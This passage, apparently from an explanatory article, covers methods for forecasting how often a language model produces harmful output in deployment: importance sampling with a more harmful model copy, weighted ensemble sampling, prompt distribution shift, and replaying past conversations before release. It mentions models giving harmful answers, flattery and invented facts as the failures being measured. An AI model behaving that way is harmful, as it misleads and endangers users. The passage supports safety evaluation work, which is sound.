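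Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given danger level were more accurate, with an average error of six- or sevenfold. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the average error for the worst prompt was about 1.5-fold. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether that prompt would fail more than half the time.

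These errors are too large for certifying that a rate is below a limit, but a forecast can still warn a developer to expect harmful outputs at a larger scale when the test found none. The forecast assumes that the test is large enough to reveal the pattern of the extremes and that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The line is also based on only ten scores, so another test of the same size could give a rather different one. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, far smaller than the billions of prompts that popular models receive.

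The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and direct sampling is an expensive way to get them. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful output more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of answer $x$ under the original and the copy, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

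$$\hat Q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in 10. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. If each of those has a weight of 1/1,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. The testers would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers in 500 answers from the original.

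Angell and colleagues tested this on the StrongREJECT questions, using their 10,000 direct samples per question as the reference. Their estimates generally matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They found similar reductions when testing for flattery and invented facts, though with only 20 questions for each.

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, even 10,000 samples contain only about ten failures, so the reference value could be wrong by nearly a factor of two. The comparison also left out questions for which direct sampling found no failures. The method therefore has good support down to about 1 in 10,000, but nobody has checked its much smaller estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

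Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge, and a copy that can produce every kind of harmful answer the original might give. If the copy almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't reveal the problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a copy by sampling only from the original and periodically shifting effort toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to become harmful.

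Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst result on new prompts. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to the test and the other 70% to stand in for deployment, and the predictions were close. But the rewordings came from only 309 original questions, so nearly every original question appeared in both sets, whereas real users will ask about things the test never covered.

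### The rate on test prompts and the rate in use

All of these methods estimate the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model never fails on English prompts but fails on 10% of prompts in another language. If 20% of users write in that language, the failure rate in use is 2%. An English-only test will find no failures whether it has 299 prompts or 100,000, and the larger test will only make the developer more confident in an estimate that is too low.

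Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user prompts and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the real ones. Most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so the benchmarks might still resemble the prompts of real attackers. There is no large public collection of attackers' prompts to check this against.

To connect the two rates, testers have to assume something about how the prompts differ. Usama and Qadir assume that no kind of prompt is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test, so the rate in use is at most $w$ times the rate in the test. With $w=5$, certifying a rate below 1% in use means certifying one below 0.2% in the test, which takes 1,497 clean prompts instead of 299. No value of $w$ is large enough if the test omits a kind of prompt that occurs in use.

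Developers with an existing product can use its conversations as test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that OpenAI has begun to use before releases. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. The share of harmful replies is a direct forecast of the rate after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, when the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

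Outside researchers don't have those conversations, but they may be able to use public ones instead. OpenAI compared failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with the rates in its own products. For 95% of the predictions, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the product rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations from one that happens once in a million, but not to certify a limit of 1%.

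Replaying old conversations makes the prompts more realistic, but ruling out a failure rate as high as 1 in 100,000 still takes about 300,000 replies with no failures. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the earlier model lacked, or how attackers will adapt to the new model. The developer can learn this only after release, by measuring the failure rate again with the same judge and comparing it with the forecast.
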